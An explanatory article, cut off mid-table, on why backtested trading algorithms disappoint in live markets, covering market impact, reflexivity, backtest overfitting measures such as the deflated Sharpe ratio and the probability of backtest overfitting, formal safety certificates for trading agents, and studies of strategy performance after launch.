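# Why Backtested Trading Algorithms Fail in Live Markets

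## What a backtest assumes about the market

A trading algorithm is a computer program that turns market data into orders to buy or sell. Some algorithms try to profit from price movements. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, describe a popular one, the moving-average crossover, which holds a stock whenever its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one. Other algorithms are meant to keep trading costs down. A pension fund that sold a large holding in a single order would push down the price it receives, so its broker uses a program that splits the sale into many smaller orders. Researchers call the full set of orders a metaorder.

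Before a firm puts money behind an algorithm, it usually runs a backtest, a simulation of the profits and losses the algorithm would have made on recorded market data. The data that went into designing the algorithm are in-sample, and data that played no part in the design are out-of-sample. The usual summary of the result is the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government note pays), divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Analysts state it per year. If μ is the average excess return per period, σ its standard deviation and q the number of periods in a year, then

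SR = (μ / σ) × √q

A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, assuming 252 trading days a year.

### How an order meets the market

Most exchanges keep an order book for each asset, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept, and if nobody will trade at that price, it waits in the book. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. The spread is the gap between the highest buy price and the lowest sell price in the book, and the mid price is halfway between them. The exchange's matching engine fills the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest order first. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far.

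Suppose a stock's recorded order book offers 500 shares at $100.00 and another 500 at $100.05, and the algorithm tries to buy 1,000. A naive backtest fills the whole order at the best recorded price, $100.00. On a live exchange, the order takes the first 500 shares at $100.00 and the other 500 at $100.05, so the buyer pays an average of $100.025 per share.

Two and a half cents is only 0.025% of the price, but many algorithms trade for profits no larger than that. If the algorithm buys because the shares will sell for $100.02 a minute later, the backtest shows a profit of $20, while the live account loses $5. An order for 500 shares would have made $10 in both the backtest and live trading, and at about 833 shares the live profit falls to zero. That order size is the strategy's capacity, above which its own effect on the price wipes out its profit.

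The order continues to affect the market after it fills. Both price levels are now empty. Sellers may suspect that the buyer has information they lack and ask $100.10. Competitors may also buy, including high-frequency trading firms, whose algorithms trade very often and hold positions briefly. The historical record contains none of these effects, because nobody bought those 1,000 shares in the recorded minute. The offer at $100.00 may still be in the record, in which case a naive backtest will let the algorithm buy the same shares again.

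Market impact is the price change that an order causes, usually against the trader who placed it. Part of it is mechanical, as when a buy order uses up the lowest-priced offers. *Order-book modelling and market making strategies* (2018) points out that other traders add to the impact because they treat an order as information and change what they send next. That paper's own backtest leaves out the impact of limit orders waiting in the book, which it describes as smaller and much harder to model. *Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) treats the impact of waiting orders as a greater concern, because a new order at the best price alters the balance between buyers and sellers there, which can hurt the strategy that sent it. Assuming that orders are infinitesimally small doesn't help much, since they will not be small in live trading.

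### The price path as a given

Backtesting programs differ in how much of this they capture. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, describe simple ones that fill every order at the mid price or the last traded price, and better ones that add a formula for market impact. Market replay goes further by playing the recorded orders back into a working order book, which matches them with the algorithm's orders. In the example above, replay would give the correct price of $100.025.

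But the recorded orders that arrive afterwards come from traders who saw a market where the price had not risen. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains that these traders' offers soon bring the price back to its historical level. A reactive simulator replaces the recorded orders with artificial traders that respond to changes in the market. When Balch and colleagues placed a large order in one, the price settled at a new level instead of drifting back.

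The assumption is easier to see in symbols. Let *a* be the orders the algorithm sends, *b* the orders everyone else sends, and *p*(*a*, *b*) the price path that results. While the exchange was recording its data the algorithm was absent, so the record contains *p*(0, *b*₀), where *b*₀ is what the others did without it. In a live market the others respond, so their orders are *b*(*a*) and the path is *p*(*a*, *b*(*a*)). A backtest on recorded prices assumes that

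*p*(*a*, *b*(*a*)) = *p*(0, *b*₀) for every *a* the algorithm might choose.

Write Π(*a*; *p*) for the profit that orders *a* earn on path *p*. Then live profit minus backtested profit is the sum of two terms:

- own impact: Π(*a*; *p*(*a*, *b*₀)) − Π(*a*; *p*(0, *b*₀))
- others' reactions: Π(*a*; *p*(*a*, *b*(*a*))) − Π(*a*; *p*(*a*, *b*₀))

Market replay captures much of an order's own impact on the price but none of other traders' reactions to the order. These two effects are harder to separate in data than in theory, because the price after a real order reflects both. Most published figures for market impact therefore include both.

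Every stretch of market history happens once, so a backtest has only the path without the order, and a live trading record has only the path with it. Balch and colleagues could measure an order's impact by running their simulated market with and without the order, using the same random numbers, and taking the difference, but they note that nobody can do this on a real exchange. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) offers a substitute that starts from the queue of orders observed while a metaorder was running and simulates many versions of the queue as it might have been without the metaorder. The resulting range of possible impacts is only as good as the model of how orders arrive.

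More historical data reduces the error from luck, but not the error from assuming fixed prices. Bailey and colleagues show that the Sharpe ratio a researcher can expect from the best of several worthless strategies shrinks with the square root of the number of years in the backtest. But suppose the algorithm buys 1,000 shares once a day from a book like the one above. Over twenty days, the backtest's average profit is wrong partly by chance and partly by 2.5 cents a share. Over twenty years, the chance error averages out but the 2.5 cents remain, because the historical prices never reflect the algorithm's own orders. Records of how prices moved when someone actually sent orders of that size would help correct this.

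The textbook chapter *The Dangers of Backtesting* states that a backtest is not an experiment and proves nothing, and that live trading is the only true out-of-sample test. It still describes backtests as useful for discarding bad strategies and for checking properties such as turnover and resilience to costs. The US *Code of Federal Regulations* requires anyone who presents simulated results for a commodity trading adviser to include a caution, and the standard wording says that the results may misjudge market factors "such as lack of liquidity". A letter from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adds that the adviser must display the caution prominently.

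### Reflexivity and ordinary change

Traders act on prices, and their actions change those prices. This feedback is called reflexivity, a term the hedge-fund manager George Soros popularized in finance. In *General Theory of Reflexivity*, Soros (2012) says that thinking serves two functions for people who are part of the situation they think about. The cognitive function is to understand the situation, and the manipulative function is to change it to their advantage. The two can interfere with each other. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but the truth of "This is a revolutionary moment" depends on the effect the statement has. A forecast that a stock will rise is like the second statement, because if traders put enough money behind it, their buying will raise the price, at least for a while.

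Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, credits Keynes, Merton and Popper with earlier versions of reflexivity. His own version is broader than a study of backtests needs, because it includes the effect of share prices on the companies themselves, which can sell new shares at inflated prices and so improve their earnings per share. It applies only to "thinking participants", and Soros raises but does not quite settle the question of whether a computerised stock-trading program is one. The question hardly matters for backtests, because a program that sells when the price falls, and whose selling makes the price fall, creates a feedback loop whether or not it thinks.

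Reflexivity is easy to confuse with other market changes, but a change is reflexive only if the algorithm's orders caused it. Soros points out that the invention of the aeroplane did not change the laws of aerodynamics. Aeroplanes meet storms, but they don't cause them. A rise in interest rates, a war, or a new exchange fee schedule is like one of those storms, because it would have come whether or not a given algorithm had traded.

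The test gives an awkward answer in one common case, when many funds find the same pattern in the same data and trade on it until it disappears. The pattern would have disappeared even if one of them had stayed out, so to each fund the change looks like an outside event. But the funds' combined trading caused it, so it makes more sense to count this case among the reactions of traders to one another.

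### Four causes of failure

A strategy that did well in its backtest can disappoint in live trading for four reasons. The table applies each one to the algorithm that bought 1,000 shares.

| Cause | What went wrong | Would a longer price history help? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among many backtests | The developer tried hundreds of rules and kept one that fitted past price rises by accident (backtest overfitting) | Yes |
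| Changed market conditions | The price rises were real but ended when the exchange changed its fees | Sometimes, if the history contains similar changes |
| The algorithm's own price impact | The order paid $100.025 instead of $100.00 | No |
| Other traders' reactions | Sellers raised or withdrew their offers, or rivals bought the same shares | No |

Reactions can be slow or unintentional. They include crowding, in which many traders come to hold similar positions and so tend to sell the same assets at the same time.

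An account statement seldom shows which cause was responsible, since all four produce returns below the backtest. A firm can narrow it down by comparing live results with paper trading, which means running the algorithm on live data without sending its orders. If the profits are already gone in paper trading, the algorithm's own orders cannot be the cause, which leaves selection, changed conditions, or rivals who found the same signal independently. If the profits disappear only once the firm sends real orders, the likely causes are the algorithm's market impact and the responses it provokes.

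### What a certificate covers

Anyone who has to approve a trading agent would like stronger assurance than a good backtest. A certificate is evidence or proof, produced before deployment, that an agent will stay within stated limits under stated assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components of such a guarantee for AI systems in general. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the world model describes the system's effects on the real market.

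Finance already has theorems of this type. Deshpande and Barmish (2018), in *A Generalization of the Robust Positive Expectation Theorem for Stock Trading*, start from a rule that runs two accounts in one stock, one betting on a rise and the other on a fall, and that enlarges whichever bet is winning. With initial stake *I*₀, feedback setting *K*, and independent returns whose mean is μ in each of *N* periods, the expected gain is

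(*I*₀ / *K*) × [(1 + *K*μ)^*N* + (1 − *K*μ)^*N* − 2]

For two or more periods, this expected gain is positive whenever μ is not zero, so the trader doesn't need to know whether the stock tends to rise or fall. Over two periods it reduces to 2*I*₀*K*μ², which is $2 for a stake of $10,000, *K* = 1 and a mean return of 1% up or down. The proof is sound under its stated assumptions, which are that there are no transaction costs, any number of shares is available at the current price, and the trader is too small to affect prices. In the two-period case, an average trading cost per dollar larger than the size of μ is enough to turn the expected gain into a loss.

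More recent certificates allow for costs. In *On Control of Drawdown*, Hsieh (2026) proves exactly when an account can keep its drawdown, the fall from its highest past value, within a chosen limit for every return in a known set. The worst loss those returns could cause, plus costs, must never exceed the gap between the account's current value and the lowest value the limit allows. For example, an account that peaked at $100, stands at $95 and may not fall below $90 can lose at most $5. If the worst possible return is −10% and costs are negligible, it can hold at most $50 of the asset.

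The weak point is the assumption that returns will stay within the known set. In Hsieh's numerical example, that set consists of 2,910 recorded days of returns on two large US funds, one holding shares and the other Treasury bonds, and nothing the account does can alter those returns. Yet the rule calls for selling after losses. If the asset falls 2%, the $50 position becomes $49, the cushion shrinks to $4, and the permitted holding drops to $40, so the fund must sell $9 worth. This is harmless for a small account, but if many large funds followed the same rule, their sales could push the price down further than on any recorded day. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that fall.

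*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) describes a program that divides money among a safe portfolio, one that follows a prediction and one that bets against it. The program reserves enough capacity in advance to cover the worst-case loss on every open position, which limits losses relative to the safe portfolio even when the predictions fail. They failed in a test on 82 held-out stocks, where neither following the signal nor reversing it beat an equal-weighted portfolio, but the protected account stayed within 0.159% of the safe one. This protects against bad predictions, but the program applies the same market returns to all three portfolios and charges a fixed cost per dollar traded, however large the order. If the account's own orders moved prices, the calculated returns would be wrong, including those of the safe portfolio.

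Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the general problem. Their definition requires the world model to include all relevant future effects of the system and its environment, overestimating them where feasible. For example, a self-driving car may complete a million safe miles, but the safety figure may no longer hold if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. In a market, including these effects means enlarging the set of possible returns to cover whatever the agent's trading might provoke. But if the worst return in the drawdown example is −20% instead of −10%, the permitted holding falls from $50 to $25. Somebody also has to justify the 20%, and they can't do so from a record of days on which the agent did not trade.

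## Why the best of many backtests misleads

Choosing the best of many backtests would lead to disappointing live results even if orders never moved prices, so researchers can study the problem with probability theory alone. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, give the example of a financial adviser who sends out 10,240 letters, half predicting that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser does the same with only the 5,120 people who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row from someone who knows nothing about the stock. A developer who tries many trading rules on one price history and keeps the best does much the same thing, usually without meaning to deceive anyone.

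### The best of N worthless strategies

A single Sharpe ratio is a noisy measurement. Suppose a strategy's true ratio is zero and its returns are independent and normally distributed. The annualized ratio measured over *y* years then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. On one year of data, the strategy has a 16% chance of showing a ratio above 1.

Now suppose a developer tests *N* such strategies, all independent of one another, and keeps the one with the highest ratio. Bailey and colleagues approximate the average value of that highest ratio as

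E[max] ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the level that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. On average, one strategy in *N* beats Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*), which is 1.28 for ten strategies. The other level, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)), is higher because only one strategy in *N* × *e* beats it, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For ten strategies it is 1.79. The weights come from γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

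The formula rests on a theorem that the highest of *N* normal variables, once shifted and rescaled, approaches the Gumbel distribution as *N* grows. That distribution has mean γ. The shift is the lower of the two levels, and the scale is the gap between them. The mean of the maximum is therefore the lower level plus γ times the gap, which rearranges into the expression in square brackets.

For ten trials on one year of data, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57. The exact answer is 1.54, so the approximation works well even for small *N*. Many investors would be pleased with a ratio of 1.57, even though it comes from ten strategies with no merit. For 1,000 trials on five years of data, the bracketed term is 3.26, and dividing by √5 gives 1.46.

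Turning the formula around gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best of *N* worthless strategies would reach only a chosen target ratio on average:

minimum length ≈ ([(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))] / target)² < 2 ln *N* / target²

The upper bound is easier to remember. It holds because the bracket is always less than √(2 ln *N*).

| Independent trials | Average best ratio, one year | Average best ratio, five years | Minimum length for a target of 1 | Upper bound |
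|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 years | 27.6 years |

Bailey and colleagues conclude that five years of data support no more than about 45 independent trials, and that beyond this a researcher is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1. "Almost guaranteed" slightly overstates the result. Under the paper's assumptions, the best ratio from 45 trials averages 1.00, but the chance that it reaches 1 is about 44%. At 200 trials the chance is 92%. The paper treats the minimum backtest length as a necessary condition only, since a longer backtest can still be overfit.

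Even a simple strategy can have enough variations to make its best backtest misleading. Seven settings with two options each make 128 combinations. On one year of data, the best of these will have a Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on average, even if none has a real edge.

The paper's example is a calendar rule, which enters the market on a fixed day each month and exits after a set number of days or a set loss. Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of the rule on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, which had no monthly pattern. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that doesn't account for the number of versions tried would give a less than 1% probability that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

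### Reusing the hold-out sample

The usual safeguard is to set aside part of the data, called the hold-out sample, and test the finished strategy on it, but this works only once. A developer whose strategy fails may change a setting and try again. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance of at least one pass in 20 independent attempts is 64%. By then the developer is using the hold-out sample to choose the strategy, so it has become in-sample data, and the formula for the best of *N* applies to it too. If a developer compares ten worthless strategies on a one-year hold-out, the winner's average ratio there is again 1.57. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to the method's assumption that the test is run only once.

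A developer can spoil a hold-out sample without running anything on it. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that any experienced researcher knows roughly what markets did in the held-out years and may design a strategy accordingly. The paper also cites advice against using a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. And if the held-out years are the most recent ones, the developer can't design the strategy using the data that probably resemble the future most.

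Testing a strategy on future data avoids most of these problems. Bailey and colleagues cite a rare good example, in which David Leinweber and Kenneth Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of prices. But six months is a short sample, and few firms want to wait even that long. Computer scientists have looked for ways to reuse one hold-out set by limiting what each test reveals. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) describes one such method, the Ladder, which was made for prediction contests and reports improvements only in rounded steps, so that contestants have less chance to chase accidental gains.

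### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Instead of reserving data, a researcher can raise the standard that the winner has to meet. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the choice of a winner among many trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation uses Sharpe ratios per period (per day, say) and starts with a threshold, the best ratio that luck alone would produce on average:

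SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

*V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the *N* trials. The researcher then divides the winner's margin over the threshold by its standard error and converts the result to a probability:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃SR + ¼(*g*₄ − 1)SR²) )

Here *T* is the number of returns and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The skewness *g*₃ is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains. The kurtosis *g*₄ is 3 for a normal distribution and rises with the frequency of extreme returns. A strategy that earns small steady profits and occasionally has a large loss has negative skewness and high kurtosis, which both increase the standard error.

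The best of 1,000 trials might have an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years of daily returns, or 0.126 per day. If the 1,000 ratios vary only as much as they would by luck, the threshold is 0.092 per day, or the table's 1.46 a year. With normal returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.89, below the 0.95 that researchers usually require. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, it drops to 0.85. If the developer had tried only this strategy, the same record with normal returns would have scored above 0.999.

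A strategy picked from a long search is very unlikely to pass this test on a short sample. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 recorded trials and 139 days of test data. With those numbers, the threshold for one strategy is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the paper's strategies came close to it.

A result of 0.89 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold would have shown a lower ratio than this one 89% of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has an 89% chance of being any good. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this kind of confusion among five common mistakes. It also relaxes an original assumption, that each period's return is independent of the last, by deriving an approximation for returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time.

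The harder problem is choosing *N*. The formula assumes independent trials, but two calendar rules that buy on the same day and sell after four and five days hold nearly the same positions. If all 8,800 versions had been independent, the best should have reached about 1.9 on average. It reached 1.27, which is closer to the expected best of a hundred independent versions. This result comes from a single random price series, so it is only a rough indication, but Gençay also found heavy overlap in automated searches by language models, where a hundred trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. Using seven instead of a hundred lowers the bracket in the formula from 2.53 to 1.39, which is easily enough to turn a failure into a pass. *VST* (2026) picked 20 portfolios from 852 correlated ones, so it describes its threshold as an upper bound. Researchers can estimate the effective number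 of trials by grouping strategies whose returns move together, but the estimate depends on how they group them.

Omitting trials from the count causes the opposite error, and authors seldom report how many they ran. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes *N* and *V* from a ledger in which the search program records every strategy it evaluates, which is much better than relying on the author's memory. But no ledger covers the trials of other researchers who studied the same price history and whose published findings suggested the idea.

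A complete ledger can also be manipulated, because the threshold depends on how widely the recorded ratios vary. Gençay proves that adding a trial with an exactly average score lowers the threshold, because the drop in variance lowers it more than the extra trial raises it. Padding a ledger of 100 trials with another 100 average ones lowers the threshold by about 23%. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for the variance, *V*, in advance, or never letting the threshold fall.

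Others may want to know how good the winner is, and not just whether it beats luck. The obvious estimate is the winner's ratio minus the expected maximum. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, notes that this makes sense if all the strategies are equally skilled, in which case the average of all their ratios would be a simpler estimate. When skill varies, the winner probably has some. The James–Stein estimator handles this by moving the winner's ratio part of the way towards the average:

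estimate = average + *s* × (best − average)

The factor *s* is near zero when the ratios vary about as much as they would by luck, and it approaches one when they vary much more. Suppose 100 strategies tested over four years average zero, the best has a ratio of 1.8, and the variance of the ratios is twice what luck would produce. Then *s* is about one half and the estimate is 0.9, compared with about 0.5 from subtracting the expected maximum. Which method is more accurate depends on how true skill is distributed, which a developer rarely knows. In Pav's simulations, James–Stein was the most accurate method when true skill followed a normal distribution, but it did somewhat worse than subtracting the expected maximum when the strategies fell into one good group and one bad group.

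### The probability of backtest overfitting

In their paper on the subject, Bailey and colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the probability that the strategy with the best in-sample result ranks below the median of all the strategies out-of-sample. To estimate it, they reuse the whole sample many times:

1. Put the returns of all *N* strategies in a table, with a column for each strategy and a row for each period.
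2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, typically 16.
3. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the best strategy in-sample and its out-of-sample rank, counting up from the worst. Divide the rank by *N* + 1 to get a relative rank ω, then compute ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the strategy is below the median.
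5. The PBO is the share of splits in which that number is negative.

For example, if the in-sample winner among 99 strategies ranks 30th from the bottom out-of-sample, ω is 0.30 and the logarithm of ω/(1 − ω) is −0.85, so the split counts as a case of overfitting. The method does not require a theory of how the strategies work or assume that returns are normally distributed.

For the calendar rule on random prices, the PBO was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then added a real monthly effect to the prices and repeated the search. The best Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 found in pure noise, but the PBO fell to 13%. The PBO was therefore much better than the Sharpe ratio for distinguishing the two cases. However, they suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%, which would also have ruled out the strategy found in the prices with the real effect.

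*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the out-of-sample sets are highly correlated because they share so many blocks. Bailey and colleagues put the estimate's standard error below 0.0045, but that figure treats the 12,870 splits as independent. All of the splits reuse the same 16 pieces of history, so the real uncertainty must be larger. In simulations where Bailey's team could calculate the right answer another way, the method's error averaged 2.1 percentage points and reached 9.9 at worst. Each of those comparisons, however, used the mean of 1,000 simulated tables, while a developer has only one table.

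The PBO also depends on which strategies the table includes. Leaving out failed strategies makes it too low, and so does adding hopeless ones for the winner to beat. It can also be too high when all the strategies are good and about equally so, because the winner's rank is then a matter of chance. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO, since the search would overfit that measure too.

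### When overfitting leads to losses

An investor who picks the winner of a search among worthless strategies would normally expect to earn nothing, before costs, but Bailey and colleagues argue that the outcome can be worse. They generated random walks with no trend, cut each in half and chose the one with the best first half. Over many repetitions, the winners had first-half Sharpe ratios of 1.2 to 2.6 and second-half ratios scattered around zero. They then shifted every walk so that its average return over the full sample was exactly zero. This time the winners lost money in the second half, and those with the best first halves lost the most.

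The reason is simple arithmetic. If the in-sample part is a fraction δ of the data, a strategy's overall average return is

*m* = δ*m*_in + (1 − δ)*m*_out

Two strategies with the same *m* must rank in opposite orders by average return in the two parts. If their volatility is also the same throughout, their Sharpe ratios must rank in opposite orders too. But this reversal follows from how the researchers built the data, and a real strategy's returns over the next two years need not offset its returns over the last two.

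Their other model is more plausible. In it, a strategy's cumulative profit *m* tends to return to a long-run level μ:

*m*ₜ = (1 − φ)μ + φ*m*ₜ₋₁ + σεₜ

Here ε is random noise of size σ, and φ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the profit returns to its long-run level μ. With φ = 0.995, half of any gap between the two closes in about 138 periods on average. The search favours a strategy whose cumulative profit *m* is, by chance, far above μ at the end of the sample. The expected change in that profit over the next *k* periods is (1 − φᵏ)(μ − *m*), which is negative. If the profit is $10,000 above μ, the strategy will lose $5,000 on average over the next 138 periods.

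Bailey and colleagues suggest several causes of such reversals, including economic cycles, bursting bubbles and overcrowded trades. For example, a rule that buys one type of share looks best just after those shares have become expensive. Crowding results from how other traders react, so a loss from a reversal can combine two of the four causes of failure.

Memory can also make a strategy's returns tend to continue in the same direction, in which case a recent winner should keep winning for a while. According to the paper, a good backtest is a sign of losses to come when advisers do not control for overfitting, but this holds only for strategies whose profits tend to reverse. Finding out how common such strategies are requires records of how strategies performed after their backtests ended, such as those from the trading platform Quantopian.

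### Corrected for selection, but still on fixed prices

All of these methods assume the backtested returns are correct. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the PBO cannot detect wrong transaction costs in a backtest. Similarly, *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program.

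Market impact is an error of this kind, and more data can make it harder to notice. The algorithm that buys 1,000 shares at a time makes $20 per trade in a naive backtest and loses $5 per trade live. Suppose its developer tried no other rule, so there is no selection to correct for, and the average backtest profit stays near $20 throughout the price history. The longer the history, the closer the deflated Sharpe ratio gets to 1. Compared with weaker rules, the algorithm would rank near the top in almost every split, so the PBO would be close to zero. A hold-out sample would show the same $20 profit, because the held-out prices don't include the effect of the algorithm's own orders either.

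## How strategies performed after their backtests ended

The deflated Sharpe ratio and the PBO estimate how much of a good backtest is luck. A more direct check is to see what the strategy earns afterward. Several groups of researchers have done this with hundreds of strategies at a time, and found that returns fell by about 40% to 75% on average. They disagree about why, partly because they can learn different things from their records.

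### What carried over from the backtest

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. Its database held each algorithm's code and the number of backtests its author had run, a record that most studies of overfitting lack. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) started with 7,152 of these algorithms and kept 888, each with at least six months of prices from after its author had finished it. The paper then compared each algorithm's results before and after that point.

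The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio, a correlation below 0.16. Backtest volatility explained 67% of the variation in later volatility. A backtest was therefore a good guide to how much an algorithm's returns would fluctuate, but a very poor guide to its risk-adjusted return.

Measurement error explains part of this contrast. Over six months, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even with no overfitting and no change in the market, the Sharpe ratio from a five-year backtest would explain only about 6% of the variation in the six-month ratio if the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5. Volatility is much easier to measure, with a standard error of about 6% of its value after six months of daily returns. The low figure for Sharpe ratios therefore shows that backtests predict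 future profit poorly, but it is weak evidence of overfitting.

The gap between an algorithm's backtest and its later results was slightly larger when its author had run more backtests. The number of backtests doesn't affect interest rates, exchange fees or rival firms' trades, so this link points to selection among backtests.

Trading in the later period was also simulated on recorded prices. The results could reflect selection, changed market conditions, and competition from traders who had found the same patterns, but not how the algorithms' own orders would have affected prices or other traders.

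### Strategies that banks sold to clients

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies as indices. The bank writes down the rules, calculates what they would have earned in the past, and continues the calculation after launch, when clients can invest. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the periods before and after launch for 215 of these strategies, which they chose from about 3,000. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the backtests averaged 10.7 years, the live periods averaged 4.6 years, and the median fall in Sharpe ratio was 73%.

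LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports median ratios of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. If the backtests had been unbiased forecasts, about half of the 215 strategies would have done at least as well live, but only 18 did. The strategies were probably not all worthless, since about half would then have had negative live ratios, and only 65 did. Luck alone is also unlikely to have produced backtests this good. A developer would have to test more than 10,000 independent worthless strategies before the best one could be expected to show a ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years.

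The 2008–2009 crisis does not explain the fall. To keep the crisis from driving the result, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared only the three years before launch with the three years after. The median fall was still 62%, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017).

Sharpe ratios fell by over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since extra rules mean more versions to try. Mathematical Investor, a blog by researchers who worked on the deflated Sharpe ratio, describes the gap as arguably the study's most significant finding. LeCompte says markets may also have adapted to the strategies.

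Suhonen and Lennkh later examined how 349 bank strategies actually performed from 2008 to 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports a return of 0.80% a year above the risk-free rate, before fees, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. Those numbers imply a volatility of only 0.9% a year, so they probably describe a portfolio of all the strategies, in which most individual gains and losses cancel out. Such a portfolio earned a small but fairly steady return.

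*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, launched from 2009 to 2025. Liu works for Resonanz Capital, the asset manager that supplied the data. After scaling every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year, Liu found that the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. This means the Sharpe ratio fell by about three-quarters, from 0.41 to 0.10.

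Liu then compared each strategy with the average of its peers in one of seven groups, such as momentum strategies, which buy whatever has recently risen. Relative to their peers, strategies lost an average of 1.3 percentage points a year after launch. That figure omits the volatility scaling, so it isn't strictly comparable with the overall fall of 3.1 points, but it suggests that much of the fall was common to whole groups of strategies. The peer averages include some backtested returns, which could also be overfitted, but Liu reports virtually identical results using only peers that were already live.

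Liu also found that strategies with better backtests did only slightly better live. Each extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with 0.14 points more in the year after, and with only 0.03 points more relative to peers. Liu concludes that backtests mostly reflect favourable conditions for a type of strategy rather than the merits of the particular one. However, one-year Sharpe ratios are so noisy that the 0.14 figure could arise without overfitting or any change in the market, provided the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The average fall in performance is stronger evidence, because this noise tends to cancel out across many strategies.

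The timing of launches also seems to matter. New strategies improved by about 0.8 points after launch when their group had recently done much worse than its long-run average, and fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points when it had done much better. Some of this is arithmetic, since a group that has just beaten its average for the whole period must have done worse at other times. The regression results are also less clear than Liu suggests. For returns relative to peers, the coefficient on recent conditions is positive. Liu interprets this as a larger fall after good years, but by the paper's definition it means a smaller one.

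If banks tend to launch a type of strategy after it has done well, its later performance disappoints both because market conditions changed and because the banks chose it because of conditions that were unlikely to last.

Liu measured crowding by counting how many strategies of the same type came out in the same year, and found no effect on the average fall in performance. But the data don't include how much money clients invested, so ten strategies with little money in them would count as more crowded than one with several billion dollars.

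### Before and after publication

Academic journals provide a longer record than the banks do. For decades, researchers have looked for predictors, which are company characteristics associated with higher or lower later returns, such as size or recent share-price gains. They usually test a predictor with a long-short portfolio, buying the stocks with higher predicted returns and selling short those with lower ones. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later.

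In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) built such portfolios for 97 predictors from 80 studies, usually using the top and bottom fifths of stocks. They split each predictor's history when the original study's data ended and again when the study was published.

| Period | Average length | Estimated return per month | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
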